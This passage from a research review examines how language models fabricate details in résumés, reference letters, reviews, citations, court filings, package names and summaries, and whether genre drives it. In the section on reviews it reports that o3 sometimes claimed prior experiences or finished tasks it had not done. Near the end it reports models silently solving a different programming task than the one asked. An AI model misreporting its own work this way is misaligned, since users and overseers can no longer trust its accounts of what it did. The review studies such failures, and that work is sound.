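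Of the 60 rewritten résumés, 58 (96.7%) had at least one unsupported claim, with an average of 6.8 per résumé. More than half of the 408 problems were new claims with no basis in the original. Others exaggerated details that were in the original, such as by dropping the word "basic" from a description of a skill. Gemini correctly judged whether a résumé contained any fabrication in 18 of 20 outputs checked from across the experiment.

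One result is directly relevant to the slot claim. Takano left names and contact details off the résumés, and Claude invented a name or other identifying details in six of the 60. Nearly every real résumé has a name at the top, and the job advertisement could not have supplied one, so the empty slot is the most natural explanation for these six cases. But Claude left the slot empty in the other 54, so the convention had a weak effect in this experiment.

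A newer model, Claude Fable 5, invented no names in 20 résumés. That could easily be luck, since a model that invents names in 10% of résumés would have about a 12% chance of inventing none in 20. Fable 5 still made unsupported claims in 18 of the 20 résumés, averaging 4.65 per résumé across all 20.

Many of the invented credentials came from the job advertisement. Takano put a requirement in each advertisement that the candidate didn't meet. In a second batch of 60 résumés, written with the same prompt, Claude implied that the candidate met it 47.4% of the time. For about every three résumés, Claude also added one credential that the candidate was listed as lacking and the advertisement hadn't mentioned. Claude most often implied that the candidate met a requirement when it was close to their real experience. For instance, it turned marketing work into "employer-branding strategy".

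These credentials were tailored to one candidate and one job rather than typical of résumés. This suggests that a genre prior matters less when the prompt contains something better to imitate. It doesn't refute the value claim, which is about subjects the model knows nothing about.

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found similar errors with three small models and 25 fictional résumés. Without safeguards, the models averaged 2.48 to 5.36 detected errors per résumé. In 79% to 89% of these errors, the model added a cloud computing service from a provider that the original job hadn't involved. In one case, a model credited a candidate who had used Amazon's tools with experience of Microsoft's. The models also credited people with using software before it existed. For example, one job that ended in 2021 listed LangChain, which was released in late 2022.

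LangChain in a 2021 job seems to come from the genre prior, since recent résumés for such jobs often list it. But Indukuri and Agrawal wrote the job advertisements to elicit invented details, and some asked for related skills, so the advertisement may be the source here too. The true number of errors was probably higher than the count, because the software checked company names and job titles but not certifications or performance figures. It would have missed an invented "reduced costs by 40%", for example.

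Reference letters call for a different kind of detail, namely praise. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, gave ChatGPT and Alpaca short biographies and asked for letters of recommendation. They swapped names and genders so the same career appeared under both a man's and a woman's name. The models wrote more than 10,000 letters. A sentence in a letter counted as hallucinated if another model classified it as not implied by the biography.

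Wan and colleagues mainly report on the tone of these sentences, not how common they were. In ChatGPT's letters, the unsupported sentences about men were more positive and more formal than the letters as a whole. Those about women had less language about leadership and initiative. Of two letters based on the same biography, one praised a woman's "easygoing nature" and the other a man's "natural talent".

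A short biography can hardly imply that someone is a joy to work with, so this method flags most of the praise in a normal reference letter. The letters therefore fit the slot claim loosely, because the genre calls for warm remarks about character and the models supplied them without evidence. The difference between letters for men and letters for women complicates the value claim. Even when the facts are the same, changing the first name and pronoun changes what the model is likely to write, so the genre has no single prior.

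### Reviews and claims of first-hand experience

A language model has never used a kettle, so if its review describes boiling water in one, the experience is made up. Because such claims are always false, it would be more useful to measure how often models make them without being asked.

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) studied fake product reviews generated from prompts that asked for made-up personal details. The prompts gave the product's title, features, description and price, and told the model to add memories or nostalgia that would suggest real use, especially in complaints about breakage or delivery. They also told it to match the tone to the star rating, vary the length, make some spelling and grammar mistakes, and give reviews "helpful" votes in realistic proportions.

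These instructions describe well what readers expect from a review. They also suggest that an assistant doesn't write like an average review page by default, because it has to be told to include mistakes and uneven lengths. Post-training may have moved the model away from the distribution it learned from the web, in which case its invented ratings might not match those on the web either.

A researcher could easily test for invented ratings by asking a model to review 1,000 restaurants that don't exist, using prompts that don't mention stars. Counting the reviews that include a rating would test the slot claim, and comparing those ratings with the ones on real review pages would test the value claim.

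Models also claim experiences they haven't had when they aren't writing reviews. According to OpenAI, o3 would sometimes "fabricate prior experiences" or say it had finished tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI gives this as an example of deception, but its deception tests measured other behavior, such as answering questions about a missing image, so they don't show how common these false claims are.

Personal experience usually takes the form of a story, and there is some evidence that unsupported text is more story-like in general. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) compared hallucinated and truthful replies in three collections of dialogue. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or not, then scored each reply from 0 to 1 using the classifier's probability that it was a story. The table shows the average scores, excluding partly hallucinated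 replies.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Sui and colleagues argue that models, like people, fill gaps in their knowledge by telling a coherent story, and that this tendency can be valuable. The evidence for models is weaker than the averages suggest. Hallucinated replies are much more story-like than truthful ones in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, but only slightly more so in HaluEval, the only one of the three datasets whose hallucinated replies all came from a modern chatbot. FaithDial's truthful group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which contain little story.

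More story-like replies were more coherent on average, but this link was also weak, explaining almost none of the variation in coherence. All of these texts are short turns in a conversation, so they don't show whether models fabricate more in genres that call for stories than in other genres.

### Listicles and press releases

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a syndicated summer supplement that recommended 15 books, only five of which existed. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked it. The authors were real, but many of the titles and plots were made up. One entry credited Isabel Allende with a nonexistent novel called *Tidewater Dreams*.

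The list had everything readers expect for each book: a title, a well-known author and a reason to read it. But two-thirds can't be taken as the error rate for AI-written listicles, because this list made the news for being so bad, and accurate ones attract no attention.

In other experiments, which come closer to a controlled test of lists, Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", each with a first item for the model to complete. No prompt had more than 15 correct answers, so a model that wrote 25 items had to repeat itself or make something up. The larger Pythia models gave more correct answers than the smaller ones, but also invented more and repeated less. The 12-billion-parameter model nearly always gave its correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions.

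The number in the heading was only one cause of the invented items. When the researchers removed "25" from the prompts, invented items still rose from 2.9 per list in small models to 6.2 in large ones, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7. Once a list has started, another item is usually a plausible continuation, whether or not the model can produce an accurate one.

Ivgi and colleagues also asked for lists about people who don't exist, such as 25 manga by the fictional artist Haru Tanemura. About 15% of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters were made up, compared with over 30% from larger ones. None of the models declined to answer. These are old base models, though, and modern assistants can at least reply that they don't recognize the artist.

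None of these studies measured press releases. Quotations from executives would be hard to score because public relations staff often write them and ask the executive to approve them. A quotation that a model makes up is false in the draft but becomes genuine if the executive agrees to it. A growth figure is easier to judge if the company publishes its accounts.

Takano's résumés are probably the nearest parallel to press releases, because both promote their subject using facts that the user supplies. A similar experiment could give a model the facts about a product launch, without a quotation or any sales figures, and ask for a press release. It would then count how often the model invents these details, leaves them out, or inserts a placeholder. Placeholders would be especially interesting, since they would show that the model had identified where a detail belongs without making one up.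 The same design would suit news stories. In HALoGEN, OLMo's summaries sometimes added a date that the article didn't contain, which suggests that models would invent details in news stories too.

### Why these rates can't rank the genres

Takano found errors in 96.7% of résumés, while OpenAI found that 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's biographical claims were false. Résumés are not 26 times worse, because the first figure is a percentage of documents and the second a percentage of claims. If a biography has 30 claims and each has an independent 3.7% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is

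1 − 0.963³⁰ ≈ 68%.

With 60 claims, the chance of at least one error would be about 90%. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figures would be somewhat lower, but a long text can easily contain a mistake even when nearly all of its claims are right.

Even error rates per claim can't be compared directly across these tests, because the subjects differ. With the same grader and no web access, o3's rate of false claims was 24.2% in FActScore's biographies and 7.9% in its answers to LongFact-Objects. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, so they probably favor well-known subjects, whereas FActScore includes obscure people by design. If a test compared reviews of famous restaurants with biographies of obscure chemists, the reviews would look more accurate even if genre had no effect.

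Accuracy also depends on the kind of request. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were incorrect. That is more than twice its rate for biographies, even though it could search the web in the conversations and not for the biographies. People ask ChatGPT about many subjects, including recent events and specialized problems, and this count included minor errors.

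A measured fabrication rate depends on what the checker can verify. Takano had a complete list of each candidate's credentials, so any addition was an error. Min and colleagues had only Wikipedia, which leaves out many true facts. A study of reviews would have no record of what happened to a particular reviewer's kettle, so it would have to ignore such claims or count all of them as fabricated, and that choice could move the rate from near zero to near 100%. To isolate the effect of genre, a researcher would have to ask models for the same fact about the same subject in several kinds of text.

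## What do fabricated citations and software packages show?

Academic references, court citations and software package names are the easiest fabricated details to check. Their form is rigid, and almost every part is a slot for a specific detail. A journal reference, for example, consists of authors, a year, a title, a journal name, a volume and page numbers. Most of the real ones are also listed in registries. CrossRef and similar databases index academic papers, law reporters print court decisions in numbered volumes, and PyPI and npm list packages for Python and JavaScript.

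### How every part of a false reference can look right

Suppose a user asks for papers on earthquake-resistant hospitals, and a model gives this invented reference:

Kim, J. and Patel, R. (2021). "Seismic response of base-isolated hospitals to repeated aftershocks." *Earthquake Engineering & Structural Dynamics*, 50(4), 1112–1130.

| Part | Why it looks right |
|---|---|
| Authors | Many engineers have these surnames |
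| Year | Engineers were publishing on the subject in 2021 |
| Title | Its phrases are common in real titles |
| Journal | It exists and publishes this kind of work |
| Volume and pages | Volume 50 came out in 2021 and is long enough to have these pages |

Some parts of a fabricated citation fit together, such as the volume with the year and the journal with the topic. A model can learn these patterns from other references, but a reference is real only if a single paper has all of its parts.

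A model that had learned the conventions of references but no actual papers would almost never produce a real reference by chance. As a rough illustration, if a field has 1,000 likely surnames for a first author, 10 likely years, 20 journals and 1,000 possible first pages, there are 200 million combinations. If the field has 50,000 papers, only about one combination in 4,000 matches a real paper.

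### An audit of ten models

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in four fields. Most were small or mid-sized commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they had no web access. Naser used one prompt to request the most important and influential papers on a topic ("seminal" works) and another to request key papers among the advances of 2020–2025 ("recent" works). Both prompts called for at least eight papers, each with its title, authors, journal or conference, and year, and included an instruction to cite only papers the model was confident existed. Naser ran each prompt three times and used software to search three databases for the closest match to each citation.

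The software found no good match for 26.6% of citations in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The rate was 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for seminal ones, and all ten models did worse on recent works. Naser attributes both differences to training data. AI papers are mostly free online, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals. Other texts also discuss seminal papers more often than new ones.

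The rates by field and by age probably don't cover the same citations. Across the whole audit, 41.7% of citations had no good match, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both of its parts. The mismatch probably comes from another set of prompts, in which the models had to pick five papers from a list of real ones. If those picks count towards the rates by field, then more than 26.6% of the citations had no good match when the models cited AI papers from memory. The picks may also have lowered the rate for GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest overall rate, at 11.4%. It gave 3,555 citations in total, and picking five papers from each of about 600 lists would account for roughly 3,000 of them.

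Many of the unmatched citations were partly real. The software scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated.

| Score | Naser's description | Share of citations below 80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probably a real paper | 58.3 |
| 50–64 | Corrupted version of a real title | 31.0 |
| 30–49 | Loosely inspired by real work | 4.7 |
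| Below 30 | No detectable resemblance to any indexed paper | 6.0 |

A model with web search checked 75 citations from the top band and judged 71 of them real. Without that band, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to about 17%. The scoring can also be too lenient, because a citation with a real title and the right year gets 80 points and passes as real even if every author is wrong.

The corrupted titles complicate the value claim because the models seem to have partly memorized particular papers and filled in the rest. A model that filled each slot from the genre prior would rarely come close to a real paper, as the arithmetic above suggests.

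The repeated runs fit the value claim better. Titles that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave at least twice. Invented titles therefore tended to change from run to run, as they would if the model drew each one from a broad distribution. The contrast may be exaggerated, because papers from the supplied lists would recur anyway.

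Naser's control prompts told the models not to cite anything, and 3,030 control responses contained no references. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them. But the slot claim is about what a model does when a user asks for a literature review or a grant proposal without mentioning references, and the control prompts didn't test that.

### Asking only for the authors

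In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked only who wrote each one. The papers came from eight fields and ranged from uncited to very famous.

The error rate was the share of all the different names in the true author list and the model's list that appeared in only one of them. If the authors are Lopez, Singh and Weber and the model answers Lopez, Singh and Brown, two of the four names (Weber and Brown) appear in only one list, so the error rate is 50%.

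For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36.4% for GPT-4o, 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of the citation count cut the odds of an error by 34–36%, after allowing for field, year, title length and number of authors. For example, one doubling would lower a 90% error rate to about 85%.

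The developers of these models don't publish their training text, so citation counts stand in for how often a paper appears in it. Zhong and colleagues checked this proxy in two open corpora and found that highly cited papers tended to appear more often.

On about 1,000 papers, DeepSeek-R1's errors correlated just as closely with citation counts when the prompt was reworded to sound emotional or authoritative. But both versions asked for a list of authors, so the tone of the request changed but the kind of text requested did not. None of the prompts let the model say that it didn't know, so an assistant that can decline might invent fewer names.

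Two smaller results suggest that the invented names follow the conventions of author lists:

- **Length:** For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. Most papers in the sample had several authors, so the models seem to have drifted towards a typical length.
- **Origin of names:** Chinese names made up 16.2% of the names in the dataset and 17.3% of the invented ones, and other groups matched about as well. When each different name counted only once, English and other Western names were overrepresented by a factor of about 1.5.

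The value claim predicts this pattern for a large set of guesses, but the researchers inferred origin from surnames alone, which is a coarse test.

In a multiple-choice version, GPT-4o had to pick the right author list from four, with the wrong ones taken from other papers in the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to retrieve information they have stored.

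Alternatively, GPT-4o may never have seen the paper but may know from other papers that these authors work on the topic. In a harder version of the test, the wrong author list included a real collaborator of the first author. GPT-4o's score dropped, which fits this explanation, but stayed well above chance.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of two open models just before the models wrote the first name. They could use it to predict about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale). The activity therefore contained some information about how well known a paper was before the models started inventing its authors.

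### Court cases

A court citation can show which court decided a case. The citation for *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, refers to page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*, which publishes only Supreme Court decisions. A model that has learned this convention can name the court without having learned about the case. The convention helps less with the *Federal Reporter*, which covers 13 appeals courts, and the *Federal Supplement*, which covers 94 district courts.

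In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models on random cases from all three levels of the US federal courts. Error rates on direct questions ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and the models did better on prominent cases and courts. They made many errors even when there were only two possible answers, such as whether a court had affirmed or reversed a lower court's decision. When asked if a case existed, the models tended to answer yes whether or not it did.

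The best-known example of fabricated citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Their filing in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Petersen v. Iran Air*. These names follow the usual form for case names, but they also fit the lawyers' own case, since both name an airline as the defendant. The prompt therefore probably influenced the invented details as much as the genre did.

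When the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, and they contained more false citations. Judges normally cite earlier decisions, so a fake opinion has slots for more fake citations. This illustrates the slot claim well, assuming nobody asked ChatGPT to put citations in the opinions.

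Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

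### Package names

Programs often rely on packages, collections of ready-made code that programmers install by name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Only 7% of the outputs included an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million names the models gave, 19.7% were missing from the package registries. The missing share averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models.

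Invented package names can be dangerous as well as useless, because an attacker can register one and fill the package with malware. A registry check will then show that the package exists.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and found fabrication rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. Earlier versions of the study overstated the rates by about a fifth, partly because a package's name in code can differ from the name used to install it, so some correct code looked wrong.

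Here too, errors depend on the subject. All 16 of the older models invented more names when the question or package had become popular in 2023. The newer models still did slightly worse on those prompts. For questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, their rates were 3.1% for those from 2023 and 2.3% for older ones. Models from 2025 and 2026 have almost certainly trained on text from 2023, so a training cutoff can't explain the remaining gap. Programmers may have written less about the newer subjects.

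Many invented names follow naming conventions. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B recommended two real packages, cffi and iris, along with "pyeawr", which doesn't exist but starts with "py" like many Python packages. The pattern is clearer in the language Go, where package names are usually web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models mostly gave addresses on the right sites, such as github.com, but more than half of the github.com addresses led to no package.

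Most invented package names aren't misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Nearly half needed at least six changes, and only 13.4% needed one or two. In addition, 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real packages in the JavaScript registry, though some of these may also fall in the groups above.

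Models also repeat invented package names more consistently than invented paper titles. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time, while 39% never did. The names that came back every time look more like the confident mistakes that small models made about strangers' birth dates than like draws from a prior.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which were one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may copy informal package names from tutorials or extend a naming convention too far. The first is the copying explanation, and it fits the earlier finding that many invented package names appear in training corpora. The second is closer to the genre explanation. Either could lead several models to invent the same names, so the overlap isn't evidence for one over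 the other.

### Why genre can't be the whole cause

Genre alone is not enough to cause fabrication. A reference to a structural engineering paper has the same parts as a reference to an AI paper, so if form alone caused fabrication, error rates should be similar for both, and for obscure and famous papers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always named the wrong authors for the least cited papers and got most of them right for the most cited ones, even though the question always had the same form.

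These results don't refute the genre explanation, because the value claim applies only when the model lacks the fact. They are what one would expect if genre determines which kinds of detail a model includes and knowledge determines whether those details are true. But one would expect the same error rates from rarity alone, because the researchers nearly always asked for the detail directly. A model that has to say who wrote an obscure paper will get it wrong whatever it has learned about the form of references.

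The evidence for a separate effect of genre therefore has to come from the details the models invented, such as author lists of typical length, surnames in realistic proportions and package names that begin with "py". These details give some support to the value claim. Apart from the false citations in ChatGPT's court opinions, these studies offer almost no support for the slot claim.

Knowledge of the subject isn't the whole cause either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest error rate of the ten models in Naser's audit of references, but the lowest of the five in Churilov's test of package names. The two studies compared it with mostly different models, so the difference in rank may mean little. It could also mean that Haiku 4.5 has learned more about software than about academic papers, or that its post-training did more to discourage guessing in code than in references.

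## Does changing the kind of text change how much is fabricated?

The studies of citations and packages mostly changed the subject and kept the form of the request the same. A test of genre has to hold the subject constant and change the kind of text, either in the training data or in the prompt. The earliest experiments close to such a test changed the training data, and they were done before ChatGPT.

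At that time, researchers usually trained a separate model for each writing task, using inputs paired with texts that people had written from them. In several popular datasets, these texts contained facts missing from the inputs, so models learned to add unsupported details.

### News summaries with facts missing from the article

XSum is a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the introductory sentence that the journalist wrote for the top of the story. It often gives a full name, an office or a year that the rest of the article may not repeat.

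Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four models summarize 500 of these articles. Three annotators then marked any words in the models' and journalists' summaries that the article didn't support. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three agreed on at least one such word.

| Writer | Misrepresents the article | Adds outside information | Either |
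|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

The models added outside information nearly as often as the journalists did, but the journalists knew the story, while the models' additions were mostly guesswork. Even for BertS2S, the only pretrained model of the four, the annotators agreed that the summary was true in only about one in nine unsupported cases.

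One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which the article didn't mention. PtGen called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". An introductory sentence calls for a name and an office, so this error fits the slot claim. It fits the value claim less well, because the wrong name probably came from the article's topic. The article mentions UKIP, whose leader at the time was Nigel Farage.

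*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a similar case. The model PEGASUS added the CNN correspondent Ivan Watson to a summary of a story that didn't mention him, probably because other stories in its training data linked him with Yemen. News reports often name a correspondent, but the topic seems to have determined which one the model added.

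### Basketball reports and short biographies

The basketball report about Houston's "six of their last seven" wins comes from RotoWire, a dataset that Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*. It pairs about 4,900 professionally written game reports with tables of statistics. The tables average 628 entries, but the reporters also drew on other sources.

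Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, could match only about 60% of the reports' content to the tables. He read 30 reports and sorted the unsupported statements about statistics. About 44% concerned history, such as recent games or career highs, and 21% concerned the team's schedule. The rest described moments in the game, combined several players' figures or drew conclusions from them. Most of these are common in game reports, so a model could learn to include them even when it has no source for the details.

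WikiBio does the same for biographies. It pairs about 728,000 Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary tables beside articles, with each article's first sentence. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues found that 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the table (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019). For instance, the table for Michael Dahlquist lists him as a drummer but doesn't name his band, while the sentence says he played in the Seattle band Silkworm.

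BLEU, the usual way of scoring these systems, made the problem worse. It counts the word sequences that a model's text shares with the human version. Dhingra and colleagues illustrated this with three sample sentences they wrote about Dahlquist. A sentence that wrongly put him in the Grateful Dead scored 0.79, while one that just called him a drummer scored 0.71. A developer who chose models by BLEU could therefore pick one that makes up such details. Their own measure, which also compares the text with the table, reversed the order, giving the false sentence 0.76 and the plain one 0.82.

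### Cleaning the training text

If models learn to add unsupported details from training examples that contain them, removing those examples should help. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) divided XSum's training set into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 that might contain unsupported content. With training set size held constant, models wrote fewer correct names and other entities as the share of doubtful examples grew, although their summaries seemed to overlap more with the journalists' summaries.

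This is good evidence that the training text caused some of the fabrication, since both kinds of example were introductory sentences from the same broadcaster. It also means that the examples differed in how often writers included information that wasn't in the article, not in genre in the ordinary sense.

Cleaning a dataset this way removes much of the data. The filter in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) kept 58% of XSum's training pairs. *mFACE* (2022) applied an automatic check to news summaries in 45 languages, and in all but three of them fewer than half passed. The check reduced the Scottish Gaelic set from 1,313 examples to 557.

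Wang kept the basketball reports but cut the sentences that the table didn't support, which made the average report more than a third shorter. He then retrained three existing models on the shorter reports. The share of the models' checkable statements that matched the table rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The simplest model improved most, from 74.8% to 79.9% on the test games, while making almost as many checkable statements as before.

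However, Wang's measure covers only statements that correspond to an entry in the table, such as a player's points or rebounds, so an invented winning streak doesn't affect the score. The experiment therefore shows that the retrained models reported the given statistics more accurately, but not how much less they invented the kinds of detail that Wang had removed.

### Labeling unsupported details instead of removing them

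*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) kept every WikiBio sentence in the training set and labeled each one by how much unsupported content it had. One estimate counted the words in the sentence that don't appear in its table. The other compared two models, one that saw the table and one that saw only the sentences.

Birth months show how the comparison works. The model without the table gives every month about the same probability, which is a genre prior in miniature. The model with the table puts nearly all its probability on the right month, provided that the table lists it. If the model without the table does better on some word, the table probably didn't support that word. The score for a sentence is

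The measure is the share of words in the sentence that the model with the table got wrong and to which the other model gave a higher probability.

Filippova divided the scores into five levels and put a tag for the level in front of each table during training. When the trained model wrote new sentences, she always gave it the tag for the lowest level. People then rated 200 of the results.

| Training | Fluent (%) | Faithful (%) | Faithful or mostly faithful (%) | Table entries covered |
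|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 90 | 51 | 67 | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 93 | 76 | 82 | 4.3 |
| Tags from the two models | 96 | 66 | 80 | 4.5 |

The tagged models trained on the same sentences as the untagged one, including all the unsupported details, but wrote far fewer of them when given the right tag. With tags from the two models, the sentences also covered as much of the table as before. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the data did worse than the tagged models. By an automatic measure, it was barely more precise than the untagged model and left out more of the table.

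The tag works much like a genre marker. It indicates which of several kinds of biography to write, and the model adds details accordingly. This supports the idea behind the slot claim, but Filippova defined the tags by the amount of unsupported content, whereas a real genre label like "press release" has no such definition. A model that learned what the tags meant was therefore bound to write less unsupported content under the lowest tag. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) later used a similar tag for text written from databases of linked facts.

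### Changing the answers a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something close to the value claim on a pretrained model, Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They hypothesized that when a model can't answer a question, it falls back on the answers it saw in fine-tuning for other questions it couldn't answer.

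One experiment used multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For questions the model already tended to get right, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For unfamiliar questions, one version of the training set also spread the answers evenly, while another used only B and C. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version moved towards an even spread, while the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C.

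The questions had the same form in both cases, so the difference came from the answers in the training examples. This is direct evidence that a model's guesses can follow a learned distribution when it lacks the fact. It also refines the value claim, because the guesses followed the answers in the unfamiliar examples rather than those in all the examples. If pretraining works the same way, invented ratings for Lantern & Rye should resemble the ratings of obscure restaurants more than those of restaurants in general. But choosing a letter is much simpler than writing a review, and Kang and colleagues didn't vary the genre.

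They also showed that the amount of fabrication can change a lot within one genre. After ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the model's biographies were true. They also used reinforcement learning that rewarded true facts and penalized false ones, with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims. This raised the share of true facts to 64% for biographies, and from 45% to 80% for plots of books and films.

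When prompted for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets. The task was still to describe a plot, but the model left out most of the expected details.

### Programming requests that nobody could satisfy

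*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) changed the prompt rather than the training data. The researchers wrote 270 programming requests that have no valid solution. Some are mathematically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Others refer to a package, algorithm or software feature that doesn't exist. The researchers also created 91 solvable requests as controls by slightly changing the impossible ones.

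They ran every request once on each of 17 open-weight models, which ranged from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the 6,137 responses using a note on why each impossible request had no solution. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

The models fabricated code or claims in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In most of the rest, they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The fabrication rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, so a difficult trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain why they didn't refuse more of the impossible ones.

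About 66% of the fabrications came with no caveat. In another 19%, the model pointed out the problem and then wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different task without saying so. These shares are rough, because Claude's labels for the type of behavior matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities. The fabrication rate for these fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

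The responses contain some evidence for the slot claim. One user, supposedly on a deadline, asked for help loading settings from a file with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a basic example, a list of options, a TypeScript version and a security tip. The request called for a few lines of code, but the response had the parts of a package's documentation page. The same model gave version 0.1.0 for a nonexistent Rust package. Rust's tools assign that number to new packages by default, so the value claim would also predict it. These are single examples, though, and assistants tend to give long answers anyway.

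### Does the wording of the request matter?

Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten templates, which they call framings. A program assigned the framings more or less at random.

| Framing | Requests | Fabrication (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 23 | 64 | 52–76 |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 26 | 63 | 51–75 |
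| "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 31 | 61 | 51–70 |
| The bare instruction | 30 | 58 | 48–68 |
| "My tech lead asked me to …" | 29 | 56 | 47–65 |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 24 | 52 | 42–62 |
| "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 24 | 50 | 38–62 |
| "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 21 | 49 | 38–60 |
| "Quick question, how do I …?" | 30 | 44 | 33–54 |
| "I'm learning … and want to …" | 32 | 43 | 32–53 |

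The fabrication rate for internal documentation was 21 points higher than for the last two framings combined, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models fabricate more when a request sounds like routine, already approved work, and less when it sounds like an open question. Adjusting for the type of request did not change how the framings ranked.

Each request had only one framing, so this comparison is weakened by having different requests in each group. Eleven requests led all 17 models to fabricate, and ten led none of them to. In a group of 23, replacing three requests of the first kind with three of the second would lower the rate by 13 points. Using many models doesn't solve this, because they tended to fabricate on the same requests.

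The published interval allows for this kind of luck, but not for Dasu and colleagues' choice to compare the highest of the ten framings' rates with the two lowest. Judging by the widths of the intervals in the table, the highest and lowest of ten such rates would differ by about 17 points on average even if framing had no effect, and by 21 points or more about one time in six.

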